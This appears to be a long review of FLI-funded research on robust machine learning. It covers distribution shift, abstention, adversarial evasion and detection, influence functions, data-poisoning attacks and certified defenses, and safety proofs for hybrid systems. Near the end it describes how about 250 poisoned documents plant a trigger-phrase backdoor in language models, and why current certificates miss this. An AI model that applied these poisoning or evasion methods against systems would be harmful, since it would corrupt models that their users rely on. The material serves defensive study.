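Liu and Ziebart addressed this by letting developers specify which features should carry over. Those features get their own ratio, while the rest keep the ratio for the whole input. In one test, a classifier learned to sort documents into six categories using their English and French versions, then had to sort other documents using their German and French versions. Guessing gives a loss of 2.58 bits on this task, and ordinary logistic regression did much worse, at 11.04. The original robust method's loss was 2.44, barely better than guessing, while the new version's was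 1.88 because it could rely on the French. But the new version brings back some of the reliance on old data that the method was meant to avoid, and a developer who chooses the wrong feature will get overconfident predictions again.

The other main weakness is estimating the density ratio. In these experiments, the team trained a second classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs and converted its probabilities into ratios. This method requires a sample of deployment inputs in advance, so it can't prepare a system for conditions nobody has seen. The second classifier can also be wrong, and the guarantees depend on accurate ratios. Liu and colleagues left the problem of inaccurate ratios in high dimensions for future work.

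Research on the problem continued after the grant. *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) cites several of Ziebart's papers. It combines importance weighting of the training data with the robust method's weighting of the test data, so neither ratio has to become extreme.

### Adversarial boxes around objects

Ziebart also used the game to train programs that find objects in photographs. People draw slightly different boxes around the same tiger, so there is no single correct answer. *ADA* (Behpour, Kitani and Ziebart, 2017) lets an adversary choose the boxes during training. The adversary tries to make its box overlap as little as possible with the predictor's, but the contents of its boxes must resemble, on average, those of the human-drawn boxes. A neural network measures the resemblance using 4,096 features. This version of the game doesn't need a density ratio.

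Behpour and colleagues tested the method on ten kinds of object from ImageNet, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the human-drawn one by more than 70 percent. The method scored 62.3 out of 100, against 55.7 for the best competing method, which had trained on extra boxes close to the human-drawn ones. When the program also had to name the object, the lead grew to 15.8 points, probably the source of the "over 16%" in the paper's abstract. On a second collection of photographs, the lead ranged from 1.8 to 9.4 points depending on the neural network.

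In *How AI Handles Uncertainty*, Davey (2018) presented the 16 percent as progress on situations that a system's training didn't prepare it for. His example was a detector that recognizes 80 percent of objects by day but only 40 percent on a rainy night. The experiments show that the method handles ambiguous labels well, but they don't test it under unfamiliar conditions like these, because the training and test photographs came from the same collections.

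Davey's article is part of FLI's series on the 2015 grants, so FLI counted the object detector among the results of its funding. The grant also helped support Liu's thesis work on covariate shift.

### Liang's three plans

Liang's proposal was broader. The technical abstract in the Future of Life Institute's archive divides it into three "thrusts". The first was to train a model for a whole family 𝒬 of possible conditions by minimizing its loss under the worst of them:

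min over models θ, max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[loss(θ; x, y)]

For a self-driving car, 𝒬 might include rain, snow and a failed camera. The family has to be broad enough to include the conditions that will cause trouble, but if it is very broad, the model must also handle conditions that will never occur, which usually makes it perform worse in common ones.

The second goal was to infer the hidden causes behind the data, and the third was to detect failed assumptions while the system is running.

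In *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, Revathi Kumar (2016) lists two publications from the project. One is about when a system should answer, and the other uses the mathematics of the second thrust for a purpose close to the third. Neither carries out the first thrust as Liang had described it. The group also studied influence functions, which trace a prediction back to individual training examples, and defenses against poisoned data.

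### Answering only when every model agrees

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, use the example of a user who asks a computer how many painkillers to take. A wrong answer could be dangerous, so the system should say "don't know" unless it is certain. Their system answers only if every model that fits the training data gives the same answer.

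The paper applies the rule to translating questions into database queries. Suppose the training data contain three translations:

| Question | Parts of the query |
|---|---|
| cities in Iowa | city, IA |
| cities in Ohio | city, OH |
| area of Iowa | area, IA |

The phrase "area of Ohio" is not in the training data, but the system can construct it by subtracting "cities in Iowa" from "cities in Ohio" and adding "area of Iowa". The same arithmetic on the corresponding queries gives "area, OH", so every model that fits the data must give this answer. The data don't show whether "area" or "of" maps to "area" in the query, so for "Ohio area" the models give different answers and the system declines to answer.

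Infinitely many models can fit the training data, but Khani and colleagues found that comparing two is enough. They write each model as a matrix M that converts counts of words into counts of query parts. If S holds the word counts of the training questions and T the counts for their queries, the models that fit are the solutions of SM = T. The program picks one solution from the interior of this set and a second at random from a small ball around the first. If any models in the set give different outputs for a question, these two will also differ with probability 1, much as a random point in a square has no chance of landing exactly on a given line. The program can therefore check each question with two multiplications, one for each model.

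The guarantee requires that one of the models under consideration is correct and that the training answers contain no errors, or at most a known number of them. It doesn't depend on which questions users ask, so an adversary who picks the questions can make the system decline more often but can't make it answer wrongly. No method with the same guarantee could answer more questions, because when two models that fit the training answers disagree, either might be correct.

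Khani and colleagues tested the system on GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about American geography, training on 600 and testing on 280. It produced a full query for 59 percent of the test questions (about 165), all of them correct, and refused the other 115 or so. The best existing system got 91.1 percent right (about 255) and made about 25 mistakes. Khani and colleagues suggested combining the two, using theirs to certify answers when it produces a full query.

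Real questions violate the paper's assumptions. For example, "largest" means "longest" for a river and "biggest" for a city. The team handled this by using pairs of words. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the perfect score on GeoQuery, which is an experimental result. Even with no mistakes in 165 answers, the true error rate could be almost 2 percent.

The rule would also be hard to apply to a large neural network. More flexible models can fit the same training data in more ways, so they all agree less often. With completely flexible models, the system could answer only questions it had already seen. The paper's acknowledgments include FLI, for a research award, and the NSF, so this is the clearest case of a result that FLI helped fund.

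### Estimating errors without labels

The hospital in the spam example wants to know how often the filter misclassifies the hospital's email, but it has no labeled examples. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, showed that the error rate can be estimated without labels if the input divides into three parts that are independent once the label is known.

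A simplified case shows how. Suppose one filter reads the subject line, another the body and a third the sender's address. Each is equally accurate on spam and legitimate mail, and their mistakes are independent. Call their accuracies a₁, a₂ and a₃, and let b = 2a − 1 for each, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. If c₁₂ is the share of emails on which the first two agree, then

2c₁₂ − 1 = b₁ × b₂

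and likewise for the other pairs. Anyone can measure agreement without labels. Suppose the filters agree on 74, 66 and 62 percent of emails for the pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3. The products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

b₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

This gives b₁ = 0.8, so the first filter is 90 percent accurate. The other two are 80 and 70 percent accurate. The method needs three filters because two would give only one equation for two unknowns.

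The square root could also be −0.8, which would mean all three filters are usually wrong. Agreement can't rule this out, so Steinhardt and Liang assume the model is at least better than it would be with its labels swapped.

Their full method handles many classes and a model's complete probabilities. It averages the scores from each part of the input, and their products in pairs and triples, then solves for the error. The amount of data needed grows roughly with the cube of the number of classes but doesn't depend on the number of features. The deployment data need not resemble the training data, and even the relation between input and label may change, which Ziebart's method doesn't allow.

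The assumption of three independent parts is much harder to satisfy. To test the method, Steinhardt and Liang built images that met this assumption by mixing the pixels of three different handwritten examples of the same digit. They trained a model on 10,000 of these images, then darkened the test images by different amounts, and the estimated loss stayed close to the true loss. They also used the estimate to retrain the model without new labels. Retraining made the model worse when the images had hardly changed, but when they had changed a lot, the retrained model did almost as well as one trained on labeled images of the new kind.

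Few real inputs divide into independent parts. If a message fools all three spam filters at once, the method treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy. It then overestimates how accurate they are, which is more dangerous than underestimating it. Steinhardt and Liang called the independence assumption the most restrictive part of their framework and asked whether somewhat dependent parts might be enough.

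### Worst-case training after the grant

Liang's group returned to the first thrust in a more practical form. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) divide the training data into groups and minimize the loss on the worst-performing one, a method called group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. The training algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high, so mistakes on that group count more. The work fits the plan that FLI funded, but it isn't a product of the grant. It first appeared in late 2019, after the longest period FLI had planned to support, and by then Liang had a separate grant from Open Philanthropy.

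In one of its tests, a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95 percent of the training pictures of waterbirds, the background is water, so a network can do well on average by relying on the background. It then fails on waterbirds over land, a failure that group DRO is supposed to prevent.

At first, group DRO hardly helped. A large network can fit every training example, so the training loss is close to zero for every group and group DRO has little left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues had to stop the networks from fitting the data so closely by penalizing large weights or ending training early. Accuracy on the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points across three tasks.

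The same group led the development of WILDS, a benchmark of ten data sets in which conditions change for ordinary reasons, such as a new hospital or a wildlife camera in a new place. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues described it in *WILDS* (2021). In detecting tumors in tissue images, ordinary training reached 93.2 percent accuracy at the hospitals that supplied the training data and 70.3 percent at a new one. Group DRO didn't help, reaching 68.4 percent at the new hospital. But it raised accuracy on the worst group from 56 to 70 percent in recognizing toxic online comments, where the groups depended on which people a comment mentioned.

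The difference makes sense because the training data contained every group of comments, so the program could give more weight to the neglected ones. The hospital network was trained only on images from the old hospitals, and reweighting those images can't teach it what images from the new one look like.

Other comparisons have found little advantage in special training methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as methods designed for new conditions. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that most such methods gave no protection against natural changes in images. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. Even for known groups, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) got similar results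 to group DRO with the simpler method of balancing the number of examples from each group.

The tests may be part of the problem. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argued that many popular benchmarks don't penalize models for relying on misleading cues. On those benchmarks, the models that do best under the original conditions also do best under the new ones, so ordinary training tends to score best. A fair test of the bird classifier would need to include many waterbirds on land.

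## Measuring and limiting the effect of malicious data

Real adversaries, unlike the imaginary ones Ziebart used to train cautious models, send spam, write malware and post fake reviews. They can poison a system's training data or alter an input to the finished model, which is called evasion. Adversarial images are an example of evasion. Three FLI grantees worked on these attacks. Benjamin Rubinstein wanted to measure how exposed a system is, and Fuxin Li wanted to recognize altered images. Percy Liang's group traced predictions back to training examples and looked for provable limits on the damage an attacker can do.

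### An attack as an optimization problem

Rubinstein told Vice that such an attacker doesn't need a bug in the code and can instead mislead the learning algorithm. His technical abstract, in Kumar's *AI Researcher Benjamin Rubinstein* (2016), treats both kinds of attack as optimization problems. Suppose a classifier gives each input x a score f(x), positive for one class and negative for the other. Evasion then means finding the smallest change δ that flips the sign:

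minimize |δ₁| + … + |δ_d| subject to sign f(x + δ) ≠ sign f(x)

The usual method is gradient descent. The attacker computes how the score changes with each feature, moves the input a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and repeats until the label changes. If a step produces an impossible input, such as a pixel darker than black, the attacker moves it back to the nearest possible one. Poisoning follows the same scheme but takes more computation, because the attacker has to work out how changes to the training data will affect the trained model.

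Deriving these gradients by hand for every new kind of model takes time and mathematical skill. Rubinstein planned to use automatic differentiation, in which software follows a program's arithmetic and applies the chain rule at each operation. One tool could then attack many models, and companies and government agencies could run it without understanding the mathematics. His group built a demonstration that altered a picture of one person's face until a recognition system identified it as another person's.

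The University of Melbourne's record of the Future of Life Institute grant marks the project as completed in 2018. It lists two papers and no software, and the general tool does not seem to have been released. The university says its AI Assurance Lab has produced practical tool sets for testing models against attacks, but it doesn't connect them with the grant. Other groups met much of the need for such a tool. Li's team, for example, ran some of its experiments with Foolbox, a public library of attacks. The grant of about $33,000 a year would not have paid for a full-time programmer.

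One of the two papers, *Large-Scale Strategic Games and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016), by Alpcan, Rubinstein and Leckie, is about games in which each player makes a very large number of decisions. The other is closer to the proposal and is about how good gradient descent is at finding attacks.

### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) studied support vector machines, which classify each new input by comparing it with selected training examples. In the version they tested, the effect of a training example at distance d shrinks as exp(−γd²), so a larger γ limits each example's effect to nearby inputs.

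They trained classifiers to tell handwritten 1s from 2s, then tried to turn 1s into 2s within 30 steps. They judged that a person would easily notice the changes beyond that point.

| γ | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 90.1% |
| 0.11 | 99.7% | 68.9% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 36.3% |
| 0.5 | 98.6% | 1.5% |

This seems to protect the classifier with little downside, since the attack's success rate collapses while accuracy hardly changes. The attack fails because the gradient no longer gives it a reliable direction. If an image's squared distance from a training example is 50, the example keeps about 8 percent of its full effect with γ = 0.05, but only about one part in 70 billion with γ = 0.5. The score is then almost flat around the image, so the gradient is close to zero and may even point away from the other class. Han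 and Rubinstein could predict which classifiers would resist without running the attack, by comparing how far the training examples' effect extends with the gap between the two classes.

They then designed a better attack for problems with more than two classes. Plain gradient descent lowers the score of the current class, f₁, but it may also lower the runner-up's score, f₂, and leave the ranking unchanged. The new method follows the gradient of the ratio f₁/f₂. Against classifiers of all ten digits with γ = 0.5, it raised the success rate from about 24 percent to 100 percent. Testing with only plain gradient descent would have made these vulnerable classifiers look fairly safe.

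The new attack works best when both scores are positive. On a second collection of digits, where the runner-up's score was negative, it succeeded 71 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the old method. On another type of network, it did slightly worse than the old method. It also can't be used with two classes, because the ratio is then always −1, so it can't show whether the classifiers in the table are really robust.

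Keeping a model secret gives only partial protection. Han and Rubinstein trained substitute classifiers on different digits from those used to train the target, attacked the substitutes, and then made the same changes to the target's inputs. Between 65 and 72 percent of these attacks worked. The paper covers only evasion, so the half of the proposal on poisoning led to no listed publication.

### Recognizing altered images

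The first-year report in Kumar's *AI Researcher Fuxin Li* (2016) is almost entirely about half of Li's proposal, when to trust a deep network's predictions. Other researchers were adding adversarial images to the training data, but attackers could nearly always find new ones. Li's team thought there were too many possible adversarial images for a network to learn them all, and tried to detect them instead.

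Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, first looked inside a network that classifies photographs and found that altered images produce weaker signals than normal ones. A normal photograph has, on average, one class with a raw score above 20, but only about one altered image in a hundred has any such class. The network still assigns very high confidence to altered images because it converts scores to probabilities by comparing them with each other, and the attack lowers the competing scores more than the top score. If only two classes matter, scores of 22 and 18 give a confidence of 98 percent, and scores of 12 and 5 give 99.9 percent.

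Li and Li's first detector looked for unusual values in directions that hardly affect the network's decision. Some altered images were five or ten standard deviations from the average in those directions, and the detector was more than 99 percent accurate. But an attacker who knew about it could remove the unusual values with little effect on the decision and still fool the network, so Li and Li abandoned it.

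Their final detector uses the network's filters, each of which responds to a small pattern, such as an edge, and produces a map of where the pattern occurs. For each map, they recorded the lowest and highest values, the quartiles, and a measure of how far the values depart from those of normal images. A chain of simple classifiers then examines the network's layers in order. Each classifier clears the images that look normal and passes the rest to the next. In one network, the first classifier cleared more than 80 percent of normal images.

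Li and Li trained the detector on 2,000 altered images and 45,000 normal ones. It was 83.4 percent accurate on AlexNet, the 2012 network, and 90.7 percent on the deeper VGG-16. It classified 97.3 percent of cases correctly when the altered images came from an evolutionary algorithm it had not encountered in training. That test was easier because the evolved images look like abstract patterns, not photographs.

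FLI's article on the project gives an accuracy above 96 percent, but the first-year report shows that this figure is the area under the curve, the probability that the detector scores a random altered image as more suspicious than a random normal one. The figure is probably for VGG-16, since the paper gives 90.7 percent for AlexNet on the same measure. The report also says that the detector can catch 90 percent of altered images with a false alarm rate below 10 percent. Such a detector would be hard to use where attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 is an attack and the false alarm rate is 10 percent, the detector raises about 111 false alarms for every attack it catches.

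A system can take such costs into account when it decides whether to answer. Li and Li proposed that it answer only if

P(normal) × P(wrong if normal) + P(altered) × cost of being fooled < cost of abstaining

Suppose the penalty is 10 for being fooled by an altered image, 1 for getting a normal image wrong, and 2 for abstaining, and the network is wrong about 10 percent of normal images. If the detector gives a 15 percent chance that an image is altered, the expected penalty for answering is about 1.6, so the system answers. At 25 percent, the expected penalty is about 2.6, so the system abstains.

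They also found that many altered images are easy to repair. After they replaced each pixel with the average of its 3 × 3 neighborhood, the network's top five guesses included the right label for 73 percent of the altered images, up from almost zero. The figure for the originals was 86.5 percent. The averaging worked because the attack depended on fine detail, but an attacker who expects the blurring can look for changes that survive it.

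The paper credits two FLI grants, one from 2015 and one from 2016. For the second year, the team planned to study the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016, in which the car failed to recognize a brightly lit truck. Nobody had altered the truck to fool the car, although FLI calls it an adversarial example in its profile. The truck was closer to the unfamiliar objects in Dietterich's project, and a detector of deliberate changes might well have missed it.

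### Attackers who know the defense

Li and Li were too optimistic in believing that their final detector would be hard to attack because its features lack the smooth slopes that gradient descent needs. A quartile is the value at one point of a map, so it has a usable slope almost everywhere, and an attacker can replace the remaining steps with a smooth approximation. Later evaluations found that similar detectors were unreliable when attackers designed images to fool both the detector and the network.

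Researchers learned to test a defense against attacks designed for it by someone who knows how it works. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini pointed out that the gradients used to train a model can also be used to attack it. Ordinary software has no equivalent, so people usually have to look for its bugs one by one. But a failed attack is still weak evidence that a defense works, as Han and Rubinstein's flat classifiers show, and only a proof covers attacks that nobody has tried.

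### Tracing a prediction to its training data

Liang's group first asked how a model's prediction would change if one training example had been missing, which is useful to know even without an attacker. Removing the example and retraining would show this, but doing so for each of 50,000 examples means training 50,000 models.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, revived a shortcut from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s. Write L(z, θ) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on an example z. If someone gives the training example z slightly more weight, the loss on a test example changes at the rate

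I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The first factor is how sensitive the test loss is to the parameters, and the last is the direction in which z pulls them. H is the average curvature of the training loss, so its inverse is large in directions where the parameters can move with little increase in that loss. Removing z from n training examples is the same as lowering its weight by 1/n, which changes the test loss by about −I/n.

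For example, suppose a hospital uses a model with one parameter, θ, which predicts that every patient will stay θ days, with a loss of ½(θ − stay)². Training on 100 patients sets θ to their average stay, say 4 days. For one patient who stayed 24 days, the slope of the loss is 4 − 24 = −20, and the curvature H is 1. For a test patient who stayed 3 days, the slope is 4 − 3 = 1. The influence is therefore −(1 × 1 × −20) = 20, and removing the long-stay patient should change the test loss by −20/100 = −0.2. Retraining without that patient gives an average of 3.80 days and lowers the test loss from 0.50 to 0.32, a change of −0.18.

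Liang said in Kumar's profile that influence functions let people track the effect of a training point "precisely". The example shows that the result is an approximation, though a good one when a single training point doesn't change the model much.

The size of the curvature matrix H is an obstacle for large models. For a model of handwritten digits with 7,840 parameters, H has 61 million entries, and for a network with a million parameters it has a trillion. Koh and Liang avoid computing H by using a known method for multiplying it by a vector, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. They repeat this to approximate H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ). They need only one such vector for each test example, and can then compare it with the gradient of every training example.

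The formula assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss. For the digit model, which meets this assumption, the predicted changes closely matched those from retraining. For a small neural network that had not finished training, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86. That network had only 2,616 parameters, so the result is little evidence of how well the formula works for much larger ones.

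In another test, Koh and Liang created a distribution shift. They took records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, of whom 24 were children under 10, and removed 20 children who had not returned to the hospital. Three of the remaining four had returned, so the model wrongly predicted that many other children would. The model's weight for being a child didn't stand out, because 14 other features had larger weights. But for one misclassified child, each of the four children in the training data had 30 to 40 times as much influence as any other patient. This would show a developer that the model had learned about children from only four cases.

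Influence functions also helped find wrong labels in training data. Koh and Liang deliberately mislabeled 10 percent of the emails used to train a spam filter. Checking the most influential emails first found the errors faster than checking at random or starting with the emails the filter fitted worst.

### Poisoning with invisible changes

An attacker can use the same mathematics to work out which training examples to change, and how. Koh and Liang tested this on a network that distinguishes dogs from fish. They trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, using 1,800 photographs. The network correctly classified 591 of 600 test photographs. For each of those 591, they tried to make the network misclassify it by slightly altering training photographs, without changing the labels or the test photograph.

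Altering one training photograph was enough for 57 percent of the 591, altering two was enough for 77 percent, and altering ten was enough for all but one. In a separate attack, changing one ambiguous training picture that contained both a dog and a fish made the network misclassify 16 of 30 pictures of Koh's dog.

The attacker in these experiments had big advantages, including full knowledge of the network and the chance to retrain it after every step. The training set was also small, and Koh and Liang expected larger ones to be harder to attack. The changes were so small that rounding each pixel to the usual 256 levels of brightness would erase them, so an attacker could not deliver them in an ordinary image file. The experiments are still good evidence that looking at training data is not enough to find poisoned examples.

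The paper's acknowledgments list a research award from FLI and a faculty fellowship from Microsoft. The FLI award probably also helped pay for the next two papers, in which the group tried to limit the damage an attacker could do.

### A limit on the damage from poisoned data

A company that learns from its users' data can remove examples that look strange before training. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang asked how much harm the best possible attack could still do in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017). They assumed that an attacker adds poisoned examples equal to a fraction ε of the clean ones, so ε = 0.03 means 3 for every 100. A filter removes examples outside an allowed set F, such as those too far from the center of their class. The company then picks the model with the lowest loss on the remaining data.

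If θ̂ is that model, its average loss on the clean data satisfies

clean loss of θ̂ ≤ min over θ of [clean loss of θ + ε × (largest loss of θ on any example in F)]

The proof starts from the fact that losses can't be negative, so the clean loss of θ̂ is at most its clean loss plus its loss on the poison. θ̂ minimizes this total, so no other model θ has a lower one. Whatever poison the attacker chose, the loss of θ on it can't exceed the largest loss of θ anywhere in F.

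Suppose one model has a clean loss of 0.30 but could lose up to 5 on some allowed example. With ε = 0.03, the limit from this model is 0.30 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.45. A more cautious model, with a clean loss of 0.34 and a largest loss of 2, lowers the limit to 0.40, so the company's clean loss can't exceed 0.40 under any attack that passes the filter. This holds even if the company doesn't use the cautious model, because the proof only requires that the model exists.

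To find the best limit, the algorithm repeatedly looks for the allowed example on which the current model has the highest loss, then adjusts the model to reduce that loss. Together, the examples it finds form an actual attack. If this attack does nearly as much damage as the limit permits, both are close to the best possible.

The effect of malicious data depended heavily on the dataset. Even a simple filter protected classifiers of handwritten 1s and 7s and of dogs and fish. But on movie reviews, adding 3 percent poisoned data raised the error rate from 12 to 23 percent. A likely reason is that a text classifier has a separate weight for each of many thousands of words, and an attacker can easily shift the weights of rare words because few clean reviews contain them.

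The certificate has two main gaps. It covers the loss on clean training data, which is close to the loss on new data only if the company has enough data. It also assumes that the attacker can't influence the filter, but a company often has to compute the center of each class from data that may already be poisoned, and an attacker can shift that center.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang followed this up in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). They placed poisoned examples close together, so that each had similar neighbors and looked normal. With 3 percent poisoned data, the attacks got past several common anomaly detectors and raised a spam filter's error rate from 3 to 24 percent. One version used influence functions to choose the examples. Anomaly detection of the kind Dietterich studied is therefore a weak defense against someone who knows which detector is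 in use.

Later certificates rely on voting instead of filtering. A developer can divide the training emails into 250 groups by a fixed rule that depends only on each email's content, train a separate spam filter on each group, and let the filters vote. One planted email can affect only one group and therefore one vote. If 150 filters vote "spam" and 100 vote "legitimate", an attacker needs at least 25 planted emails to produce even a tie, whatever the emails contain. The drawback is that each filter is trained on only 1/250 of the data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refined the method by training the filters on overlapping sets of smaller groups, which raised the share of predictions with a certificate by a few percentage points.

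### A certificate for altered inputs

In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) addressed evasion. They sought a guarantee that changing each pixel by up to ε could not alter a network's answer. Suppose f(x) is the correct class's score minus another class's score for an image x. Such a change can reduce f by at most ε times the largest total slope of f near x, where the total slope is the sum of the absolute values of the slopes for all the pixels.

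Suppose pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1, the lead is 2, and the total slope is never more than 15. The lead can then fall by at most 1.5, so the answer is safe. If the only available limit on the slope is 30, the lead might fall by 3, so there is no certificate. The network could still be safe, because the slope's true maximum may be lower than 30.

Finding the steepest slope is hard because each unit in the network's hidden layer is either on or off, and the slope depends on which ones are on. With 500 units there are 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations. Raghunathan and colleagues replaced the search over combinations with a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently. The result is always at least as large as the true maximum slope, so a certificate based on it is valid.

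A loose limit is of little use for a network trained in the ordinary way, so the team added the limit to the training loss to train networks that were both accurate and easy to certify. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, they produced a network whose error rate no attack with ε = 0.1 could raise above 35 percent.

That error rate is poor for a task on which ordinary classifiers are about 99 percent accurate, and the method handled only networks with one hidden layer. But the guarantee covered attacks that nobody had thought of yet. Working separately at about the same time, Wong and Kolter trained a deeper network with a certified error rate below 5.8 percent for changes of the same size.

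### Influence functions in language models

*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applied Koh and Liang's method to language. Many explanations of a text classifier highlight the words that mattered most, but this helps little when the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another, because the answer depends on how the two sentences relate. A list of influential training examples can show that the classifier relies on a crude rule, such as counting the words the sentences share.

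Other researchers found that for larger networks, influence functions were often poor at predicting the result of retraining. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) explained much of the mismatch. Retraining a network can lead to a quite different solution, whereas influence functions describe a small adjustment to the existing one. In effect, they estimate what would happen if the network had to do worse on one example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters about the same. This estimate is still useful for finding mislabeled data, but it doesn't show how the network would have turned out without the example.

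In 2023 a team at Anthropic led by Roger Grosse applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation of the curvature that required less computation. Larger models drew more on training passages related in meaning to the output, while smaller ones drew more on passages that shared words with it. Surprisingly, a training passage's influence fell to almost nothing when the order of its key phrases was reversed.

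Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), searched all 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train an 8-billion-parameter model. Their method was the best at finding passages that affected the model's answers, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. The text that makes a model give an answer is often not the text that supports it, so a user who wants a source for a claim needs a different tool from a developer who wants to know why the model made it.

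The developer's tool is the relevant one for poisoning, and the need for it has grown. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

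A limit like Steinhardt, Koh and Liang's would not rule this out. It depends on the share of poisoned data, which approaches zero as the training set grows, and it applies to the average loss. A hidden trigger hardly affects the average because ordinary users almost never type it. The voting method counts individual documents, but would require training hundreds of separate language models, each on a small part of the text.

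### Certified robustness since 2018

Randomized smoothing made it possible to certify much larger image networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) described the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image barely affects the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets at least a share p of the votes, the answer is safe against any change of length less than

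R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Length here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. The method uses only the network's outputs, so it works with networks of any size or design. The certificate is statistical because p is estimated from noisy copies of each image, and the original experiments used 100,000 copies per image.

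On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified that their classifier labeled 49 percent of test images correctly and would keep those labels under any change of length 0.5. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71 percent by removing the noise with an image-generating model before classification. The guarantee is still narrow. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a typical ImageNet picture, shifts each color value by about a third of one brightness level out of 256. The guarantee also doesn't cover a rotated image or a sticker on a road sign.

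Other researchers improved exact verification, which is closer to Raghunathan's approach. Since 2020 they have compared their programs at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each task specifies a network, a range of inputs and a property, and the program has to prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit. α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. It computes upper and lower limits on each unit's value and carries them through the network. If the limits are too loose to decide, it splits the problem into two cases, with a unit on or off, and tries again. Such programs can also check networks that control physical systems, but proving the whole system safe requires a model of how it moves.

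Rubinstein, who set out to build attacks, now works on certificates too. His recent papers listed in the ML Anthology include *AdaptDel* (2025), which extends smoothing to sequences such as text by deleting random parts instead of adding noise, and a certified defense against poisoning for systems that learn from records of past decisions. *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, which he wrote with two colleagues, showed that rounding errors in a computer's arithmetic can leave an adversarial example inside a range certified as safe. The theorem behind the certificate is correct, but it applies to exact real numbers, which the computer only approximates.

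## Proving that the controller of a physical system is safe

André Platzer's project at Carnegie Mellon dealt with hybrid systems, in which a computer makes decisions at separate moments and something physical, such as a car, moves continuously between them. A safety proof for such a system has to cover the motion as well as the decisions.

### When a car may accelerate

Suppose a car is driving toward a parked truck at v = 10 m/s. The car can brake at B = 5 m/s² or accelerate at A = 2 m/s², and its computer makes a new decision at least once every T = 0.1 seconds.

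A braking car stops after v/B seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it needs v²/(2B) meters, which is 10 meters here. If the car accelerates instead, it may keep doing so for the full 0.1 seconds. In that time it travels vT + ½AT² = 1.01 meters and reaches v + AT = 10.2 m/s. It then needs 10.2²/10 = 10.404 meters to stop. The car may therefore accelerate only if

distance to truck > vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/(2B) = 11.414 m

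The proof extends this from one decision to a whole journey by using an invariant, a condition that stays true however many times the system repeats its cycle. The invariant is that the distance to the truck exceeds v²/(2B), so the car can still stop. While the car brakes, its stopping distance and its distance to the truck both shrink by v meters per second, so the safety margin stays the same. If the car accelerates, the test above ensures that it can still stop at the next decision. A car that starts with enough room to stop therefore never hits the truck, regardless of its speed or how many decisions it makes.

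Fulton and Platzer's survey of their approach, *Safe AI for CPS* (2018), uses a version of this example in which a disturbance can change the car's acceleration. If the disturbance can add as much as 1 m/s², the car may in effect accelerate at 3 m/s² and brake at only 4 m/s², and the required distance rises to 14.3 meters.

### Differential dynamic logic

Platzer's differential dynamic logic expresses such claims in a form that a computer can check. It describes the car with a short "hybrid program":

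((?far enough; a := A) ∪ (a := −B)); t := 0; {p′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 and t ≤ T}

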